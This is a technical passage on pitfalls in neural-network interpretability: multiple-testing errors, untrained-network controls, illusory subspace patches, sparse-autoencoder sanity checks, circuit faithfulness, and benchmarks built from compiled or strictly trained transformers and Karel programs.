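In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis, which reported brain regions that responded to emotion. The analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis finds an explanation in a system that has no relevant mechanism.

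At a significance threshold of 0.05, about one test in twenty passes by chance when no correlation exists. Suppose a researcher tests each of the 4,096 numbers in each of CodeLlama's 32 layers for a correlation with "this variable is an integer". That makes 131,072 tests, and about 6,550 should pass even if the activations carry no information about types. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Reporting only the best result from many layers and positions causes the same problem. Testing the chosen layer and position on fresh data avoids it.

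*The Dead Salmons* demonstrates this error on BERT with random weights. Using 300 film reviews, it finds components whose activity correlates with whether a review is positive, though it says these correlations would probably not remain significant after statistical correction. Strong effects that did not come from training are a harder problem. Random layers scramble their input but erase little of it, so a probe can often still recover what was in the text.

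The control is to run the entire method again on networks with the same architecture and random weights. Let T be the method's score on the trained network and B the number of untrained networks. Then

p = (1 + number of untrained networks that score at least T) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 untrained networks match or beat the trained one, p = 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty untrained networks are enough to get a p-value below 0.05, because the smallest possible value is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

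*The Dead Salmons* ran this test with 100 untrained networks on each of three probing tasks. In classifying reviews as positive or negative, every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the untrained networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the untrained networks. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the vectors that represent individual tokens, and random layers pass it on.

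In the third task, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers kept the trained token vectors and randomised only the layers after them. The probe explained about 45 per cent of the variation from the token vectors alone and about 38 per cent after the last random layer. The trained network's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training had added something beyond what the token vectors held. Randomising the token vectors too would have mixed their contribution with that of the later layers.

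The paper suggests using a task whose answer cannot be read linearly from the tokens as a contrast. Programs can supply such a task. The declared type of `cap` appears next to the variable's name, so a probe may be able to find the type even in an untrained transformer. But computing the running sum in `total` requires comparisons and additions, which random layers are unlikely to perform in a form that a linear probe can read.

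A probe can be about equally accurate on a trained and an untrained network but more selective on the trained one. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 96.6 per cent on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 per cent on an untrained network, but its selectivity was 31.4 points on ELMo and 20.6 on the untrained network. They concluded that the probe relied less on word identity in ELMo and more on properties that had emerged in training. Neither comparing with an untrained network nor measuring selectivity shows that the network uses the information.

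### Patches that activate a dormant pathway

Patching tests what affects the output, but the edit can activate a pathway that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this can happen when researchers patch only one direction within a component.

The effect needs two directions. One is disconnected: it differs between the two inputs, but nothing later in the network uses it. The other is dormant: it could change the output, but it has the same value on both inputs. Patching either direction alone does not change the output. Patching along their sum takes the difference in the disconnected direction and writes it into both, which changes the output through the dormant direction.

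Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden neurons hold (x, 0, x), and the output layer weights them by 0, 2 and 1. The first neuron is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal.

Now take a base input of 1 and a source input of 5. The hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the base activation to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes

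0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The network would give this same output if the patch had replaced x, but the third neuron still holds 1. The whole effect comes from the second neuron, which is always 0 in an ordinary run.

They found the same pattern in the language model GPT-2 Small on the task from the last section, where one of two named people gives something to the other and the model supplies the recipient's name. They used DAS to search for one variable, which of the two names came first, at two places around layer 8. The table shows the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100 per cent means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

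| What the patch replaced | Hidden activations of the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, the effect mostly vanishes without the disconnected part, and replacing the whole activation slightly strengthens the correct answer. In the residual stream, all three patches work. The MLP compresses 3,072 hidden numbers to 768, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions are disconnected, and a search can easily find such illusions there. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones. They recommend searching in the residual stream and checking any result with other experiments.

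### The dispute over the illusion

Wu and colleagues, whose team developed DAS, object that the test can reject a correct direction. They apply it to the third neuron of the copying network. Raising that neuron by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so the test counts part of the third neuron's direction as disconnected. Removing this part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a patch along that vector gives 1.8 instead of 5.

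This result depends on the length of the remaining vector. Makelov and colleagues define a patch for directions of length one. If we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length, the output is 5 again. The illusory direction also gives 5 after the same steps, because only one direction in this small network affects the output. The example therefore shows that the test can miss an illusion, but not that it rejects correct directions.

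Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 experiment is stronger. The 46.7 per cent reduction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, although GPT-2 solves the task about 92 per cent of the time. They take this to mean that DAS did not find the variable, which is the right result for that MLP. They add that a fall in the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50 per cent in the preference for that name. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components contribute to the answer, so a component that accounts for half of the preference matters even if it cannot change the answer alone.

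Makelov and colleagues also reported illusions when they edited facts in a model, for example to make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues criticise this experiment because it trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only mean "return the other answer", and it would probably fail on new facts. They think DAS needs many training examples and separate test examples.

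The two teams agree on where the variable is. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and found directions that passed 70 per cent of swaps in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP. The teams disagree about what an effect in the MLP would mean. The MLP could contain two real subspaces whose contributions normally cancel, and Wu and colleagues would call finding them a discovery about distributed representations. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, since the effect also appears with random weights. For testing a method against a known program, the random-weight result is the stronger evidence, because an MLP with random weights cannot have learned to compute the variable.

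A direction can have a larger effect than the whole component without being an illusion, because other parts of the component may push the opposite way. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that even the residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues considered genuine, had a larger effect than the whole vector (140.7 against 123.6 per cent). The paper also warns that comparing the size of effects cannot establish that a direction represents the intended variable.

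Another approach is to check whether the patched activation is one that the network could normally produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) separates harmless departures, which do not affect behaviour, from "pernicious" ones that activate hidden pathways. A software library for interpreting reward models, *reward-lens* (2026), measures how far a patched activation a lies from ordinary ones with mean μ and covariance Σ:

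D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)).

By default it flags activations with D above 2. This threshold needs care because ordinary activations from a normal distribution in d dimensions typically have a distance of about √d, or 28 for a 768-dimensional vector. Checking only the length of the edit is not enough either. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that patching one direction never moves the activation further than the natural difference between the two inputs, yet it can still activate a dormant pathway.

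Researchers can also change how they choose the subspace. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces that are nearly independent of one another, without searching for large effects on the output. Such a search would be unlikely to combine a disconnected direction and a dormant one into an illusion.

Random subspaces of the same size are a simpler comparison, but they usually contain little of the activation's variation. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) patched activations from a model into a further-trained version of it. Replacing a subspace linked to the model's reasoning removed 75 per cent of the accuracy gained in that training. Replacing a random subspace had almost no effect (−3 per cent), but replacing the eight directions with the most variation removed 22 per cent, so the random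 control alone would have overstated how specific the reasoning subspace was.

### Sparse autoencoders and random features

An SAE reports thousands of features at once, and people can attach plausible names to many of them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features were known. They created 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each example by adding together about 20 of them in varying amounts. They set the SAEs to use the correct number of features and the correct average number of active features per example.

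An SAE can reconstruct activations well whether it recovers nearly all of the true features or almost none. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all among the most common. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features per example, recovered 43 per cent. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, while a related design, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200.

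No one knows the true features of a real language model, so the team compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which training could change less. One version kept the feature directions at their random starting values, and another let them move only slightly. A third froze the random weights that determine which inputs activate each feature. If the usual scores measured learned features, the ordinary SAEs should have scored much higher.

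| Measure | Restricted SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| How easily a feature can be described | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| How well single features predict known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The restricted versions came close to ordinary SAEs on the first three measures and fell further behind on the last. Each still trained some of its parts, so none was entirely random. In the version with slight movement, directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, so training could determine up to 36 per cent of a direction's squared length. The comparison undermines the scores as evidence for meaningful features, but it does not show that ordinary SAEs learn none.

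### Circuits that are faithful because they are large

A circuit can reproduce a network's output because it contains most of the network. Suppose a behaviour needs 10 particular connections out of 1,000. A random circuit with 900 connections contains all 10 about 35 per cent of the time, and one with 100 connections almost never does. A faithfulness score therefore means little without the size of the circuit, and circuit searches need a limit on the number of components.

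The control is to draw many random circuits of the same size and compute the p-value in the same way as for untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons* credits Shi and colleagues (2024) with the closest existing test of this kind for circuits. Random circuits are often a weak baseline because most small ones leave no intact path from the input to the output, so a circuit can outperform all of them and still include connections that do nothing.

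Redundancy causes a different error, which *The Dead Salmons* illustrates with a tiny network. Components A and B each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A alone reproduces every output if we set B to 0, and B alone does the same if we set A to 0, so either component looks like the complete circuit. Comparing it with a random circuit of the same size would not reveal the error, since the random circuit would also contain either A or B and score perfectly. An intervention can separate the explanations, because setting A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the network output 1, while a circuit with only B predicts 0. A wrong circuit can even score higher on faithfulness than the right one, which is easiest to check in a network built to run a known program.

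### Errors and their controls

| Error | Control | What the control misses |
|---|---|---|
| A probe memorises a label for each word or name | One random label per word or name | A cue that many names share |
| Test examples leak into the training data | A new random label per occurrence | Every surface cue that predicts the real labels |
| A probe reads variable names | Neutral renaming, with a new run of the model | Other cues, and whether the probe or the model relied on the names |
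| A probe reads position | Real labels shuffled within each position | Cues other than position |
| A probe reads text that passes through the layers unchanged | The same architecture with random layers | Whether the trained network uses what it adds |
| One of many tests succeeds by chance | A correction for the number of tests, or fresh data | A surface cue that also appears in the fresh data |
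| A subspace patch opens a dormant pathway | Patching the whole component, and removing the disconnected part | Subspaces that normally cancel, and whether the direction represents the intended variable |
| A subspace has an effect only because it holds much of the variation | Random and high-variance subspaces of the same size | Other directions that affect the output for unrelated reasons |
| SAE features score well without matching the network's own | SAEs with partly random, fixed weights | Which individual features are genuine |
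| A circuit is faithful only because it is large | Random circuits of the same size | Unneeded connections and redundant routes |

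## Networks built to run a known program

Researchers can test an interpretability method on a network built to run a known program by comparing the method's output with the program. They can generate the network's weights with a compiler or train it under penalties that force it to follow the program. A compiled network is more certain to run the intended program, but its weights are less realistic than those of a trained network.

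### Select and aggregate

*Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Every RASP variable except a selection (described below) is a sequence with one value per input position. `tokens` holds the input and `indices` holds the positions, counted from 0. Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. A program must use `select` and `aggregate` together to move information between positions, as an attention head does.

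*Tracr* uses this example, which computes at every position what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

`select` compares all pairs of positions and returns a grid of ones and zeros. Each row shows which positions one position reads from. With the comparison `<=`, every position selects itself and everything before it. `aggregate` then averages `is_x` over the selected positions. For the input `x a c x`:

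| Position | Token | `is_x` | Row of `prevs` | `frac_prevs` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | c | 0 | 1 1 1 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1/2 |

Other programs use different selections. To reverse a sequence, for example, each position selects the one at the opposite end, and `aggregate` copies the token from there.

At least two RASP programs could implement the function `total`. For the list 3, 9, 4 with a limit of 5, an elementwise step in both programs replaces the 9 with 0. One program then averages 3, 0, 4 over the whole list, which gives 7/3, and multiplies by the length to get 7. The other uses `prevs` to average the elements up to each position, which gives 3, 3/2 and 7/3. It multiplies each average by the number of elements so far to get 3, 3 and 7, the running sums from the trace. Both programs return 7, but only the second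 has a running sum as an internal variable. The person who writes the program therefore chooses whether to include that variable, which the trace alone does not determine.

### From a program to weights

Tracr compiles a RASP program into a transformer in six steps:

1. It turns the program into a graph with `tokens` and `indices` as inputs, one node for each operation, and `frac_prevs` as the output.
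2. It lists the values each variable could take. If the only letters are x and y and inputs have at most three tokens, `is_x` can be 0 or 1, and `frac_prevs` can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. For some programs the list includes values that never occur.
3. It translates the operations separately. `is_x` becomes an MLP that works as a lookup table. `prevs` and `frac_prevs` together become an attention head, in which the selection determines where the head attends and the aggregation determines what it copies.
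4. It assigns these blocks to layers so that each value is ready before a later block needs it.
5. It gives every variable its own dimensions of the residual stream and reserves them through all the layers.
6. It combines the blocks within each layer and writes out the weight matrices.

An attention head gives every position at least a little weight, while a selection consists of ones and zeros. To approximate the selection, the compiler multiplies the scores that determine the weights by 100, which leaves nearly equal weights on the selected positions and almost none elsewhere. The weights must also add up to 1, so if a row selects nothing, the head attends to a marker at the start of the sequence.

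For inputs of up to four tokens drawn from the letters a, b, c and x, the compiled network has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Six dimensions encode the token, five encode the position and one always holds 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Each layer begins with attention, but the program needs an MLP first, so the first layer's attention and the last layer's MLP do nothing.

Because every dimension has a label, we can see exactly where a probe can mislead. The network computes `is_x` in its first MLP, but one of the token dimensions in the input already holds 1 whenever the token is x. A linear probe for `is_x` would therefore score 100 per cent on the input, before the network has computed the variable.

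### Why compiled weights are unlike trained ones

Most of the weights and activations in a compiled network are zero, and each variable has its own coordinates. Trained networks spread variables over many neurons and reuse dimensions for several features. A method that examines one coordinate at a time could therefore do well on compiled networks and fail on trained ones. *Tracr* describes success on compiled networks as a "minimum bar" for a method. Failure on compiled networks can also be misleading, because some methods might depend on properties that only trained networks have.

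The compiler's paper trained a matrix to compress the residual stream, with the aim of making the compiled networks more realistic. The training penalised changes to the network's output and to each layer's output. For the program above, 6 dimensions worked about as well as the original 14. With 8 dimensions, the compressed network kept the variables it needed in mostly separate directions, discarded the letters a, b and c, and represented positions in overlapping directions.

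Compression made the compiler's labels unreliable for a network that runs a sorting program. For each number in a list, the program counts how many numbers are no larger, which gives that number's place in the sorted list. The compiled network stores the place with one dimension per possible value. After compression, the network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. It appeared to store the place as the size of a single number instead. A method that reported the original encoding would have matched the compiler's labels but been wrong about the compressed network.

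To produce more compiled networks, Thurnherr and Scheurer had language models write the RASP programs. The models' success rate fell quickly as the programs became harder. The resulting dataset, TracrBench, contains 121 compiled transformers. Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend it for testing methods but not for developing them, because it is small and its transformers' weights differ greatly from trained ones.

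### Training a network to keep the known circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) use a compiled network as a template for training a more ordinary one. The new network has the same number of layers but usually more attention heads. They assign each compiled MLP to the new network's MLP in the same layer, and each compiled head to a random head in that layer. The remaining components should play no part in the task.

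An earlier method, interchange intervention training, trains the network to pass interchange interventions on the assigned components. It does not constrain the unassigned ones.

Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 in a single step. The network adds three components, A = 3x + 2, B = x and C = −x, and only A is assigned to that step. For a base input of 1, the network outputs 5 + 1 − 1 = 5, which is correct. Taking A from a source input of 5 gives 17 + 1 − 1 = 17, which matches the program's output after the same swap. But taking B from the source gives 5 + 5 − 1 = 9. B affects the output even though it is not in the supposed circuit, and training on swaps of A would never reveal this.

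Strict interchange intervention training adds a penalty for such effects. With A now standing for the program, N for the network, b for the base and s for the source, each training step reduces three losses:

- swap loss = Loss(A(b; V ← V(s)), N(b; L ← L(s)))
- strictness loss = Loss(y, N(b; U ← U(s)))
- behaviour loss = Loss(y, N(b))

V is a variable of the program, L is the component assigned to it, U is an unassigned component, and y is the correct output for the base. The strictness loss penalises the network in the example for outputting 9. Gupta and colleagues trained their main networks until every swap in the validation data gave the required output, for both assigned and unassigned components.

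InterpBench contains 86 such networks. Of these, 85 run RASP programs, including 59 from TracrBench, and one performs a simplified version of the task of naming a gift's recipient. The weights of InterpBench networks are distributed much more like those of ordinarily trained networks than the weights of compiled networks are. Removing the components that ACDC rejected also changed accuracy in a way closer to ordinary networks than compiled networks did.

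Tests on new inputs mostly supported the answer key. In the 16 main networks, swapping a component outside the circuit usually changed no outputs, and never more than 9 per cent. Replacing the component with its average gave similar results, but replacing it with zero did not. In one network, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed 75 per cent of outputs. This is probably because the strictness loss stops an unassigned component from carrying information about the input but allows it to add a constant, which averaging preserves and zeroing removes. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may not be "entirely true", but note that many researchers consider zero replacement unreliable.

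Even so, a known program provides a more reliable answer key than human analysis does. In GPT-2 Small, swapping the first MLP changed the answer to the gift task in 99.9 per cent of cases. The published circuit for this task omits that MLP because the original analysis did not study it, so a method that correctly reported it could be penalised.

### How circuit discovery methods score

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on their 16 main networks. Two were ACDC and edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to approximate ACDC faster. A third, EAP-IG, averages gradients at several points between the original activation and its replacement. Subnetwork probing (SP) learns which components to keep, with a penalty for keeping many, and Edge-SP does the same for connections.

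All five methods can return larger or smaller circuits, so the team measured the area under the ROC curve, which summarises performance across circuit sizes. The area is 1 if a method ranks every true connection above every false one, and 0.5 if it ranks them at random. ACDC scored significantly higher than every method except EAP-IG. An earlier comparison had found no clear difference between ACDC and SP, but here the difference had a p-value of about 0.0004.

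EAP did poorly, though the networks may be part of the reason. Gupta and colleagues found that the networks had very small gradients, possibly because they were trained to pass every swap. A method that relies on gradients might do better on an ordinary network. But small gradients can't be a handicap for all such methods, since EAP-IG also uses gradients and did about as well as ACDC.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, used the same 16 networks to test CircuitLasso, which performs no interventions. It predicts each component's activations from those of earlier components with a weighted sum, and penalises the weights so that most become zero:

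minimise ‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁.

X holds the recorded activations, A holds the weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A nonzero weight counts as a connection. Because the method relies on correlations, it could link two components that merely respond to the same part of the input.

Yin and colleagues scored each circuit by its structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of connections one would have to add or remove to turn it into the reference circuit. If the reference has two connections and a method reports one of them plus a false one, the distance is 2. The table shows averages per network. Its last row is a baseline calculated from the 53 true connections in the 16 reference circuits.

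| Method | Missed connections | Spurious connections | SHD | Misses as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 2.23 | 0.85 | 3.08 | 72% |
| EAP-IG | 1.65 | 0.54 | 2.19 | 75% |
| CircuitLasso | 1.90 | 0.44 | 2.34 | 81% |
| An empty circuit | 3.31 | 0 | 3.31 | 100% |

EAP was barely better than reporting nothing. Even EAP-IG, the best of the three here, found only about half the true connections. CircuitLasso's advantage is speed. With the gift task included, it averaged 16 seconds per network, compared with 49 for EAP-IG and 34 for EAP.

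The low numbers of spurious connections are weaker evidence of accuracy than they appear, because nine of the reference circuits have only two connections and a method can usually avoid false positives by reporting fewer connections and missing more. Two networks accounted for all of CircuitLasso's spurious connections and about four fifths of EAP-IG's. In one of these networks, all three methods missed all three true connections and reported two false ones.

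### Explaining the components of a known circuit

A circuit shows which components matter but not what each one does. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built AgenticInterpBench to test how well language-model agents can work out what the components do. It contains 84 of the InterpBench circuits, with 163 annotated components. The agent receives a circuit and examples of the network's inputs and outputs, and has to explain each component and identify the overall task.

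The researchers wrote the reference explanations by tracing each component back to a variable in the RASP program. They also tagged each component as an indicator, aggregator, router, mapper or combiner. In the example program, the MLP that computes `is_x` is an indicator and the head that averages it is an aggregator.

Khan and colleagues' agent inspects a component's activations, proposes a hypothesis, and writes code to test it with an intervention. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries another. They ran the agent with four language models. Besides tag accuracy, the table shows the quality of the written explanations, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of tasks described correctly. Two language models graded the text, and the lower grade counted.

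| Model | Correct tags | Quality of explanations | Correct task descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

The tags are the easiest part, since 72 of the 163 components are mappers and an agent that always answered "mapper" would score 44 per cent. The stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, and failed more often at designing or running tests. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but only 52 per cent of its attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Using networks built for a benchmark also reduces the risk that an agent will repeat a published analysis from memory, which is why Khan and colleagues left out the gift task.

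### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Most networks have no known circuit, so researchers often choose between candidate circuits by their faithfulness. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the more faithful of two equally sized circuits is also the better one. They used ten InterpBench networks and four tasks for which researchers had already worked out circuits in pretrained language models. In these tasks, a model names the recipient of a gift, completes a year so that it is later than a given one, completes the documentation of a Python function, or spells an acronym.

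The first experiment used altered versions of the reference circuits instead of circuits found by a discovery method. The team removed some of each circuit's connections at random and added the same number from outside it. They replaced either one connection or between 5 and 75 per cent of them, and made up to 30 versions at each level. For the acronym task, they replaced attention heads instead of connections. They created all the candidates before scoring any, and discarded only duplicates.

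They then scored each circuit S in two ways. Faithfulness compares the circuit's output probabilities p_S with the full model's probabilities p_M on 100 validation prompts:

F(S) = −average of D_KL(p_M ‖ p_S).

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The other score, Q(S), is the share of the circuit's answers on 100 new prompts that match the full model's, including its mistakes. For the year task, Q instead measures how often the circuit gives a later year. Faithfulness misranks two circuits if Q is higher for one and F is higher for the other.

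Both scores require something to replace the signals from outside the circuit. For Q, the researchers always used activations from other prompts, which they call resampling. For F, they tried resampling, averages and zeros. These are the results for pairs of edited circuits on InterpBench:

| Replacement used for F | Pairs misranked, range over ten tasks | Median loss in Q | Misranked pairs that lost at least 5 points |
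|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 0.7–16.3% | 0.5 points | 24% |
| Average | 1.1–21.6% | 1.5 points | 36% |
| Zero | 8.4–70.2% | 13.7 points | 70% |

Some reversals under resampling are harmless. Suppose the full model gives two answers probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.90 and 0.10. The first has the better F because its probabilities are much closer to the model's, but the second has the better Q because its top answer matches the model's. It isn't obvious that the second circuit is better. Losses of five points or more over 100 prompts are harder to dismiss, and resampling produced 1,138 of them on InterpBench.

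Resampling was more dependable when one of the two circuits was the known one. An edited circuit sometimes scored higher on faithfulness than the known circuit, but never when it was worse by five points or more. With zeros, however, edited circuits in one network scored higher than the known circuit in 72 per cent of comparisons, and these higher-scoring circuits were worse by 61 points on average.

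Strict training permits constants in unassigned components, and zeros remove them, which may explain part of this. It cannot explain all of it, because zeros also misranked 19 to 53 per cent of pairs in the pretrained models, which were not trained this way. Averages misranked 6 to 25 per cent of those pairs, and resampling misranked 4 to 8 per cent.

The second experiment used circuits found by running EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP 30 times on every task, all the same size as the reference circuit. In the pretrained models, faithfulness under resampling misranked 13.2 per cent of pairs from Edge-SP, 15.9 from EAP, 20.6 from ACDC and 24.4 from EAP-IG. The losses were small, averaging between 0.9 and 2.0 points, so the circuits in a pair were often similar in quality. On InterpBench, misranking rates ranged from 2.5 to 16.2 per cent and average losses were all below 0.4 points.

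Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to what they call context distortion. A circuit's components receive signals from outside the circuit. When a researcher replaces those signals, the components compute with unfamiliar inputs. A circuit can then score well because it tolerates the replacements, even if it reproduces the model's behaviour less well.

To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the second experiment. Each involved a loss of at least 0.5 points, and the misranking also appeared on the test prompts. They restored some of the outside signals to the values the full model computes, left the circuits unchanged, and recalculated F. They tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair and counted a success only if the same set also corrected the ranking on the test prompts. This worked for 96 pairs. For 60 of them, restoring the signals into about 5 per cent of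 the receiving components was enough.

The experiment is good evidence that the replaced signals contributed to these errors. It does not provide a better score, because the restored signals may contain information that the circuit could not compute alone. If the researchers restored every signal, any circuit would reproduce the model exactly.

A circuit with a higher Q is also not necessarily closer to the true mechanism. In one InterpBench network, the known circuit agreed with the full network on 97.8 per cent of answers, while the circuits that EAP-IG found averaged 100 per cent. In another, replacing three quarters of the known circuit's connections still left 90 per cent agreement on average. Q also depends on an intervention, so when F uses zeros and Q uses resampling, a reversal may only show that different circuits score better under the two replacements. The study therefore shows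 that selecting by faithfulness can yield the circuit that behaves worse under resampling, but it does not show that this circuit has the wrong mechanism.

The researchers also had to decide which connections belong to the known circuit. InterpBench specifies the circuit's components, but their evaluation was based on connections. Keeping only the listed connections could cut off part of what a component contributes, so they kept every outgoing connection from those components. In one network, this increased the circuit from 30 connections to 587. Counts of missed and spurious connections depend on such choices, even if everyone agrees on the program.

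### What built networks leave untested

Each InterpBench network performs one small task, whereas a language model runs many computations in the same components. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders because the InterpBench networks have too few features for a meaningful result. They argue that a method that fails on such simple networks will not give faithful results on large models. But they also found very small gradients, which weaken this argument because the way they built the networks may itself cause a method to fail.

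The imposed structure also makes the test easier. Strict training assigns each step of the program to a whole attention head or MLP and penalises any other component that affects the answer, which discourages the redundant routes that can mislead a circuit search. The training does not specify which direction inside a component holds the variable, so the known program cannot be used to check whether DAS or a probe has found the right one. Compiled networks do specify the direction, but only because the compiler gives each variable its own coordinates.

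Finally, the researcher permits only one mechanism, but a network trained freely on the same task might use another. *Thinking Like Transformers* compared the attention patterns in its RASP programs with those of transformers trained on the same tasks. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), the similarity varied, and the patterns for reversing a sequence matched only partly. A method that scores well on a built network might therefore still fail to recognise a mechanism produced by training.

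## Small transformers trained from scratch on programs

Researchers can also control only a network's training data and let training determine its mechanism. They design a small language, generate all the training text and train a transformer on it normally. An interpreter still supplies every fact about the programs, but researchers don't know in advance which facts the network will represent as internal variables, so they have to test this with interventions. They also know exactly what text the network was trained on and can examine the network at any stage of training.

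### A robot on a grid

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2024, first released in 2023), Jin and Rinard asked whether a model shown only the start and end of each run also learns what happens in between. They used a reduced version of Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles and markers. The reduced version has five operations and no loops or conditions, so each operation produces exactly one new state.

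Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 training examples and trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on them to predict the next token. Each example lists five random starting grids, each with the final grid that a program produces from it, and then the program itself, which has six to ten operations. The examples omit the intermediate grids. At test time, the model received five new pairs of grids and had to write a program that turned every starting grid into its final grid.

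For the first half of training, about 10 per cent of the model's programs were correct, and at one point it answered every prompt with nine `pickMarker` operations. In the third quarter, its programs became more varied and accuracy reached 25 per cent. In the last quarter, accuracy rose to 92.4 per cent.

The researchers trained probes to read three facts from the model's activations as it wrote a program: the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. The three accuracies had a geometric mean of 63.2 per cent for a linear probe and 82.3 per cent for a probe with two hidden layers. In the second half of training, these scores and the share of correct programs rose closely together.

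### Changing what the operations mean

A probe with hidden layers can do some computation itself. The activations might hold only the starting grids and a list of operations, and the probe might have learned to apply the operations to the grids. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis.

Control tasks with random labels cannot rule out that the probe itself has learned to run the operations. If each state of the robot gets a random label, no rule connects the label after one operation to the label after the next. A probe that had learned to run the operations would therefore do well on the real labels and badly on the random ones, so its selectivity would be high even if the model had not tracked the robot.

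Jin and Rinard's semantic probing intervention instead keeps the text of each program and changes what the operations do:

| Operation in the text | Original meaning | Flipped meaning | Adversarial meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `turnRight` | turn right | turn left | move |
| `turnLeft` | turn left | turn right | turn right |
| `move` | move | move | turn left |
| `pickMarker` | pick up a marker | pick up a marker | turn right |
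| `putMarker` | put down a marker | put down a marker | turn left |

Suppose the robot starts facing north with no obstacles nearby and runs the program `turnRight`, `move`. Under the original meanings, it ends one square to the east, facing east. Under the flipped meanings, it ends one square to the west, facing west. Under the adversarial meanings, it ends one square to the north, facing west.

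The researchers reran the model's programs under each set of new meanings and trained new probes to predict the resulting states from the original activations. If the activations held only a record of the program, a probe should learn to run it under the new meanings about as well as under the original ones.

| Probe | Original | Flipped | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
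| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse under the flipped meanings, which is evidence that the model's states hold more than a bare record of the program. The control also exposed a false positive. Early in training, probes scored equally well under the original and flipped meanings because the model kept writing the same few programs, whose effects are easy to learn.

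But the drops are small compared with the scores. A probe that still reaches 80.6 per cent when the meanings are flipped must be doing a good deal of the computation itself, either by running a stored list or mirroring a stored path. So the test does not show how much of the original 82.3 per cent came from the model.

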